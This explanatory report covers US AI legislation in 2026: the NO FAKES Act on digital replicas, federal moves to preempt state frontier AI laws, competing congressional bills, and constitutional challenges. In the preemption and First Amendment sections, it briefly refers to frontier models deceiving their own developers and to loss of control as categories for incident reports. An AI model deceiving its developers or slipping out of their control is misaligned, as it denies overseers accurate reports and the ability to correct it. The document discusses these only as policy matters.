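The committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18. Supporters call the vote unanimous, but a voice vote does not record how each senator voted. Senators Alex Padilla, Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt expressed concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

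On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected but told Blackburn he was happy to work with her. Raw Story reports that he asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites such as The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Senator Chris Coons, the bill's lead sponsor, replied that the bill had already gone through hearings and committee votes and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

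A bill can still become law after an objection of this kind. Senator Cory Booker blocked Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act in the same way in 2024, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* recounts, and it became law the next year. Supporters of the NO FAKES Act were still urging Congress to pass it in late November 2026, but this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill is not law by then, its sponsors must reintroduce it.

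Blackburn has also tried to include the bill in a larger package that would set child safety rules and preempt some state AI laws. Combining them could win votes from senators who want a national standard, but it would make passing the replica rules depend on a much harder negotiation.

### The case for the bill

Performers, agencies and record labels argue that people should control copies of themselves wherever they live. SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter in support. Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency Creative Artists Agency, argues that the principles of copyright and licensing should extend to AI replicas (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The record labels' trade association, RIAA, adds that the White House's framework for AI legislation supports the bill (*Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

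In Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026), Coons says the right should protect people "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The removal procedure supports his argument, since an eighth grader could send a notice without hiring a lawyer. The right to sue would help her less. If she sued a classmate with no money, the $5,000 award might not cover the cost of the lawsuit, even though the court would order the classmate to pay her legal fees if she won.

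TikTok and YouTube also support the bill. Large platforms already remove content on request under copyright law, so the new system would be familiar to them. A small forum would find it harder to build a fingerprinting system, and Padilla has asked for duties that suit platforms of different sizes.

### The case against it

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also criticized the bill, telling Roll Call that it gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content.

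The bill's supporters can point to its exemptions, counter-notice and penalties for abuse, all protections that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation.

Counter-notices may still be too slow to protect political satire. Suppose a comedian posts a realistic parody of a senator on October 20, before an election on November 3. The senator sends a notice, and the site removes the video the next day. The comedian finds a notary and files a counter-notice on October 23. The site cannot restore the video until November 6, three days after the vote, and even then it does not have to. The comedian also risks the $25,000 penalty if a court later decides that he misrepresented his defence.

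The site also has an incentive to remove the video. It faces no penalty under the bill for removing a lawful parody, but if it leaves the video up and a court rejects the parody defence, it could owe $25,000 or more. Under the bill, a platform owes only actual damages if it reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica. This limit does not cover a realistic parody, which is a replica, even if the platform reasonably believed the satire exemption applied. Extending the limit to reasonable beliefs about the exemptions would answer much of the censorship objection without weakening the singer's claim.

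The bill would also let a claimant use a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader. A court clerk would issue the subpoena after checking the paperwork, and no judge would first have to consider whether the upload was lawful. The claimant would have to swear to use the information only to protect rights under the act, but an anonymous critic of a powerful person could be harmed simply by being named.

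The EFF's point about privacy is also partly right. A right that heirs can license for up to 70 years, and must keep using in public to renew, protects the commercial value of an identity more than it protects privacy. But a narrower privacy law might not help the singer, because the cloned song reveals nothing private about her. Her complaint is that somebody took her voice and may take her work.

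NetChoice also objects, correctly, that the bill would not create a uniform national standard. Most existing state replica laws would remain in force, so a film studio would have to follow both the federal rules and those of several states. Removing the exception for older laws would make the rules more uniform, but it could take away rights that performers in Tennessee and California already have.

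### Synthetic performers who depict nobody real

The NO FAKES Act would protect only identifiable people, living or dead, so it would not require a label on an invented spokesperson in an advertisement. If the invented face happened to match that of a little-known real person, the committee's amendment on coincidental resemblance would usually protect the advertiser.

General federal advertising law has no equivalent of New York's label rule. The FTC can act if a synthetic performer misleads consumers about something that matters to their decision to buy, but an advertiser that uses one without making any misleading claim does not have to disclose it.

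Congress considered but did not pass a broader rule, the AI Labeling Act of 2023. The bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would have required AI systems to put a clear disclosure on the pictures, video and sound they generate, including synthetic performers. The NO FAKES Act would leave New York's and California's advertising label requirements in place, since it would displace only claims that protect a real person's voice or likeness.

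## How federal preemption and the Constitution limit the state laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that could displace state laws. But President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, some members of Congress want to override them, and companies can ask judges to strike them down as unconstitutional.

### Why an executive order cannot void a state statute

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause ranks the Constitution, the laws Congress makes, and treaties above state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials and does not have that rank. It can change which lawsuits the Justice Department brings, but a company covered by SB 53 must still comply with that law after the order is issued.

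The Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. The Court held that the memorandum did not bind Texas because neither Congress nor a treaty had given him that power.

A president can sometimes get the same result through an agency. A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority over the subject. No statute gives any agency general authority over how companies develop AI models.

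If Congress legislates, it can preempt state laws expressly, with a clause that identifies which ones it displaces. Without such a clause, a court can still find implied preemption if the federal rules leave no room for state ones, if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. If a federal law made the results of biological weapons tests secret, for example, a developer could obey both that law and SB 53, because SB 53 allows redactions that federal law requires.

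### What the December 2025 order directed

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gives agencies these tasks:

| Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing but challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
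| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the task force | March 11, 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to states with laws on the list | March 11, 2026 |
| All agencies | Consider similar conditions for other discretionary grants | No date |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | Start within 90 days of the list |
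| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law preempts state rules that make AI models alter truthful output | March 11, 2026 |
| White House advisers | Draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws | No date |

The frontier laws are obvious candidates for the Commerce Department's list, because the order tells the department to include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers "to disclose or report information", and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The FCC's standard would also compete directly with the frontier laws. But Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and it would have trouble showing that this authority covers a developer's plan for preventing misuse of its model. The FTC's task matters less here, because none of the three frontier laws requires developers to change a model's answers.

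The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and the state's own purchase and use of AI, and it leaves room for other topics. These exemptions limit only what the White House may put in its draft bill, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

#### Conditions on broadband money

The order's broadband condition applies to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which are the funds not needed for building networks. The condition puts financial pressure on states, but a state that lost this money would keep its AI law.

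The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress may attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the spending. An agency can add a condition only if the statute allows it. A state would argue that Congress funded BEAD to connect homes to the internet, and that reports about model weights have little to do with that purpose. The order addresses this objection by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting state AI laws threaten the broadband program.

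For other grants, agencies may ask a state to sign a binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. Such a promise could suspend a law in practice without repealing it. But California, New York and Illinois each elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so an attorney general might refuse to honour a promise the governor made.

### What the administration has done since

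The Justice Department set up the litigation task force in January 2026. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House released its legislative recommendations in March, but states kept passing AI laws.

The administration's later moves concerned other kinds of law. In July it made a proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the December order had also used as an example. Colorado had already repealed the law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its suit against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (*Raw Story's Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban (2026)*). Such a statement gives the judge the government's opinion but is not binding.

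The department created another AI task force in November, with a different job. It coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI and is the department's link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

Federal officials have begun asking developers for some of the same precautions as the states. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request and released them widely only after getting approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the Super Intelligence Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, while Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. These requests have no more power to preempt a state law than the December order did,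 but they make it harder for the administration to call the Illinois audit onerous.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The next serious attempt at preemption, a draft called the Great American AI Act, was much narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

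The draft would make much of SB 53 federal law, including the framework, the transparency report and confidential reports on risks from internal use. Developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out several differences from the state laws:

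- An incident would not have to cause actual harm before a developer had to report it.
- A model's deception of its own developer would not be a reportable incident.
- A frontier developer would need over $50 million in revenue to have any duties at all.
- Licensed outside organisations would judge whether a large developer's precautions were adequate, beginning within a year and repeating every six months.

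The draft's penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be less strict than the state penalties, because a state could punish several violations on the same day. For a single continuing violation, the draft looks much stricter. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, but perhaps only $1 million in California.

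In return, states could not enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate what happens after a company releases a model, and their general laws would remain in force. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and choose to receive the confidential reports.

The boundary between development and release would cause disputes. A framework covers testing and security before release, so the state duty to write one would probably be unenforceable. The duty to publish a transparency report is harder to classify because it arises only when a company releases a model. California could argue that this duty regulates release, and a developer could answer that most of the report describes tests done during development.

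Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also lists California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on provenance marks, among the laws the draft would preempt. The draft would replace the state mandate for provenance marks with voluntary federal standards. New York's label requirement for synthetic performers should survive because it regulates how advertisers use AI. Rules on publishing digital replicas should also survive.

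The preemption would end after three years. A preempted state statute is unenforceable but not repealed, so SB 53 could then take effect again without another vote in California.

### The bills that keep stronger state laws

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the narrower FRONTIER Act of July 2026, which kept preemption. Section 9 of the act barred states from placing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. According to the summary, the clause was aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe.

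The July bill's reporting duties were wider than the states' in that its summary lists unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents without requiring an injury. On that wording, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, and two stronger proposals followed. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, and that none would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

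| Proposal | What developers would report or submit to | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, reports on internal use, outside assessments | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, reports on internal use, annual audits | Blocks state duties on the same subjects |
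| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, and approval before release | Keeps stronger state laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frameworks, incident reports and testing by government evaluators inside the company | Keeps stronger state laws |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would create the licensing system that California and New York avoided, and give the government's informal approval of new models a legal basis.

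The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go further. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the state laws would remain the main source of binding duties until then.

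Dropping preemption risks losing Republican support. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state laws, and the new cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan. His side gained preemption from the bargain. He has not formally joined the revised bill, and Maloy is the only Republican supporting any of the three bills.

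Congress could also revive preemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Any proposal that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both the House and the Senate.

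### How a federal standard can satisfy state law

The three frontier laws already provide for a federal rule that matches their own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter.
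2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard files a declaration with the state.
3. The developer then counts as complying with the matching state duty for as long as it meets the federal standard.
4. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits.

If Congress passed the reporting rules of the Great American AI Act draft without its preemption clause, a developer could have to file under both federal and state systems, even though each state had tried to avoid that. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, so they could hardly accept a 15-day federal deadline as equivalent. California has the same 15-day deadline, but it might still refuse because the federal definition leaves out deception by a model.

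Federal guidance documents are often voluntary, but a developer that chose to rely on one under these clauses could face a state penalty for not following it. The state attorney general could act even if no federal official wanted to.

Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make implied preemption less likely. They weaken the argument that state duties obstruct a federal system, since a company may be able to satisfy both with one set of documents. But a state agency can decline to designate the federal rule, and no state clause can override Congress if it expressly preempts state law.

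### The free-speech tests

The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. How strictly a court examines a law depends on the kind of speech involved.

| Kind of law | Usual test | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts or compels noncommercial speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
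| Restricts truthful advertising | *Central Hudson* (1980) | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without restricting more speech than necessary |
| Requires factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech | *Zauderer* (1985) | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, and no undue burden |

States usually lose under strict scrutiny and usually win under *Zauderer*, so the choice of test often decides the case. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California had made certain clinics that oppose abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to those notices, citing the controversy over abortion.

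False statements also have some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. A legislature can punish falsehoods that cause a recognised legal harm, as fraud and defamation do, but usually cannot ban a statement just because it is untrue. False or misleading advertising is not protected.

### Kohls v. Bonta and political deepfakes

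In July 2024, the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a fake campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California responded that September with two laws. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content in the months around an election and required satire to carry a label. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued immediately, and others, including the platform X and the satire site The Babylon Bee, later joined the litigation.

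Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections but found the law far too broad. It covered false content that was merely likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A candidate can answer such content with more speech or, in serious cases, sue for defamation.

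The labeling requirement did not save the law, because the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's videos it would have filled the screen, making the jokes hard to tell. However, Mendez's 2024 order left in place a spoken notice for audio recordings, which suggests that a small factual label has a better chance of being upheld.

He struck down AB 2655 on a different ground, holding that it was preempted by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability. He therefore did not need to decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

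The rulings do not bind judges in other states, but many state deepfake laws have the same features. A law limited to knowingly false statements about when or where to vote would be easier to defend than one that covers anything likely to damage a candidate.

### X Corp. v. Bonta and reports to the state

The ruling most relevant to the frontier laws concerned California's AB 587, which required large social media platforms to send the attorney general a report twice a year for the state to publish. Each platform had to state, among other things, whether and how it defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how it dealt with them.

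X sued in 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in September 2024. The court reasoned that defining hate speech or disinformation means taking a position on a political controversy, so these parts of the law compelled noncommercial speech and had to pass strict scrutiny. They would probably fail, because California could have served its interest in transparency with narrower requirements. In February 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce them, but platforms still have to publish their terms of service.

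The same court had reached a similar result a month earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The law in that case required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court treated the reports as compelled speech even though they went to the state and not to the public.

### Applying the tests to the state laws

#### Safety frameworks

A challenger would argue that SB 53 resembles AB 587. Experts disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and SB 53 makes a large developer explain how it identifies and reduces that danger. A company that considers the danger imaginary must still discuss it in terms the legislature chose. A judgement about how much risk is acceptable is also an opinion, unlike a statement of price or ingredients.

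California's best answer is that a framework describes the company's own product and conduct. AB 587 concerned what platforms thought of their users' speech, which is close to an editorial decision. SB 53 covers whether a company tests its models, who can copy the weights and what the company does after an accident. Governments ask makers of cars, chemicals and medicines for similar information. A company may also say that it does very little, so the state is not forcing it to express the state's opinion.

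California's answer seems stronger for most of the framework. The risk assessments are more open to challenge, because *NetChoice v. Bonta* also involved a duty to assess dangers. But those dangers came from lawful speech that children might read, while SB 53 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, and the dispute would then be over whether a narrower law could serve it.

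SB 53's ban on misleading statements raises a separate problem. The ban covers false claims to customers about a model's safety, which are ordinary misleading advertising, but it also covers noncommercial speech such as testimony to legislators, where *Alvarez* gives false statements more protection. A court could solve this by blocking the ban only for noncommercial speech.

#### Confidential incident reports

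Confidential incident reports are probably the reporting duty safest from a First Amendment challenge. Airlines report accidents and employers report serious injuries, and hardly anyone considers these duties censorship. Companies have to provide little information on the form and do not have to publish any of it on their websites, so they do not have to repeat the state's message to their customers.

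Keeping the reports secret does not fully protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge, as *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows. In the deception category, the developer must also conclude that its model's behavior demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a damaging judgement on its own product. A state could avoid this problem by asking only for the facts and leaving the conclusion to officials. Summaries of risks from internal use contain more opinion, so a requirement to file them would be easier to challenge than a requirement to report that somebody stole the model's weights.

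#### Synthetic performer labels

New York would defend its advertising label under *Zauderer*. It would argue that the label discloses a fact, whether a human performed in the advertisement, that the advertisement is commercial speech, and that adding a few words imposes little burden. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has upheld mandatory calorie counts on restaurant menus under this test.

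The same court's decision in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) is advertisers' best precedent. Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The state did not claim that the milk was unsafe, and the court held that consumer curiosity alone could not justify the label. An advertiser could make the same argument against having to disclose an AI-generated jogger in the background of a car ad. It could add that the law's exemptions for radio voices and consenting celebrities' replicas cast doubt on New York's concern for consumers.

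The label is easiest to defend when viewers would judge the product by the performer's body. When the performer is a background figure, New York would have to rely on a more general interest in knowing whether an advertisement shows real people. California's law should be somewhat easier to defend because it covers only prominent figures, although it also prescribes the label's wording more closely.

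#### Replica rights

In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had shown a human cannonball's entire 15-second act without his consent. The Court reasoned that the broadcast threatened his ability to earn a living from the act. A voice clone that sings new songs can threaten a working singer's living in the same way. Unlike a general ban on deepfakes, a replica law also protects an identifiable person who can agree to the use.

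But *Zacchini* concerned an entire real performance, and most replicas are new works. In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the Ninth Circuit refused to let a soldier use California's right of publicity against the film *The Hurt Locker*, which he said was based on his life. The court applied strict scrutiny because the film was not an advertisement. Tennessee's rule against publishing a person's voice without authorization is the most vulnerable to this reasoning because it also covers noncommercial recordings. Illinois's rule is more likely to survive because it is narrower and has a firmer exemption for satire.

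The rules on replica clauses restrict what a studio can make an actor sign, so free speech is a weak objection to them. The Constitution also limits state laws that impair existing contracts, and a studio could object that California's rule can make a clause signed decades ago unenforceable. California could reply that the rule does not affect the rest of the contract, applies only to new performances and serves a legitimate public purpose.

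Section 230 also limits claims against platforms. Courts disagree about whether its exception for intellectual property claims includes a state right of publicity. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), however, the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, allowed a television presenter to sue Facebook over the use of her image. A platform could therefore be liable for an unauthorized clone in one part of the country but not for the same clone in another.

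### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The December order's objection that some state AI laws regulate beyond the state's borders is based on this principle.

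The leading modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a voter-approved California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the law in effect regulated how farmers in places like Iowa house their animals. The producers argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

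All nine justices rejected that argument. Many ordinary state laws affect people elsewhere, and a company that sells in several states normally has to follow the rules of each. The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade far outweighed its benefits to Californians. They lost that argument five to four, but the justices in the majority gave differing reasons. Six justices accepted that courts may still weigh a law's burdens against its benefits in some cases.

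*Ross* makes a general attack on the frontier laws difficult. The laws treat a developer in San Francisco like one in Seattle, and their main burden is paperwork for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The risk to weigh against that burden is a catastrophe that could kill people in any state. If the pork law in *Ross* was not too heavy a burden, a requirement to publish a safety plan probably isn't either.

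A developer with no connection to California would have a better case. Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Texas, uses it only there and has no staff or customers in California. SB 53 has no express location limit, so it seems to require the company to publish a transparency report if it releases the model to a single business in Houston. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the enacting state. A judge would probably refuse to apply SB 53 to the Texas company, or read a limit into it, and leave the act in force for everyone else. New York's location limit avoids this problem.

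### One national rule or fifty

Obernolte and Trahan argue for a national rule in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They praise some state laws as serious work but say the risks "don't stop at state lines". A model that helps someone attack a power grid in Ohio may have been trained in California, and Ohio voters had no say in SB 53.

The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that states lack, and a state emergency agency would need it to judge a serious warning. But the federal government does not yet have enough staff for the job. Trahan's office puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million a year, and the Great American AI Act draft would have raised it to $100 million.

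The technology industry's main argument is about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association is leading the campaign for a single set of rules, although companies have lost on this issue in the Senate and in Connecticut. The December order also says that 50 sets of rules would be hardest on startups.

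This complaint is weak against the three frontier laws as they stand. The laws share most of their text, a developer can write one framework for all of them, and the most expensive duties do not apply to startups with little revenue. The complaint would become much stronger if the states' requirements diverged, as they would begin to under California's AB 1, which has a lower computing threshold and a 24-hour reporting deadline. If New York and Illinois kept their present rules, a company would then need to follow two definitions of a frontier model and three reporting systems.

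Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act and has not. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a state may try "novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country". Illinois is trying a yearly audit, New York a specialised office, and California strong whistleblower protections. Congress can copy whichever works best, and most of the structure of the federal drafts already comes from state laws.

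State laws are imperfect experiments, because a bad rule in California could slow down a model used everywhere. Experiments also need results open to examination, and the states keep incident reports secret. Still, a mistake in one state's law is easier to correct than one in a federal law that bars every state from trying something else.

Many state officials want federal rules as well as their own. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). In a letter published that month by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked for a strong federal minimum that states could add to and warned senators not to remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

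The most serious objection to preemption on the June draft's terms is that the state laws would have stopped being enforceable before the federal assessments could begin. The draft's outside assessments would have been tougher than anything in SB 53, but a regulator would first have had to write rules and license the assessors. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty is in operation.

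A federal minimum has the opposite weakness, since it adds a set of rules without removing any. Congress could reduce that burden by creating one incident form and one place to file it, with copies going to each state that asked. The equivalence clauses would let all three states accept the form without passing new laws, provided the federal deadline was no longer than 72 hours and the federal definition of an incident was at least as broad as theirs.
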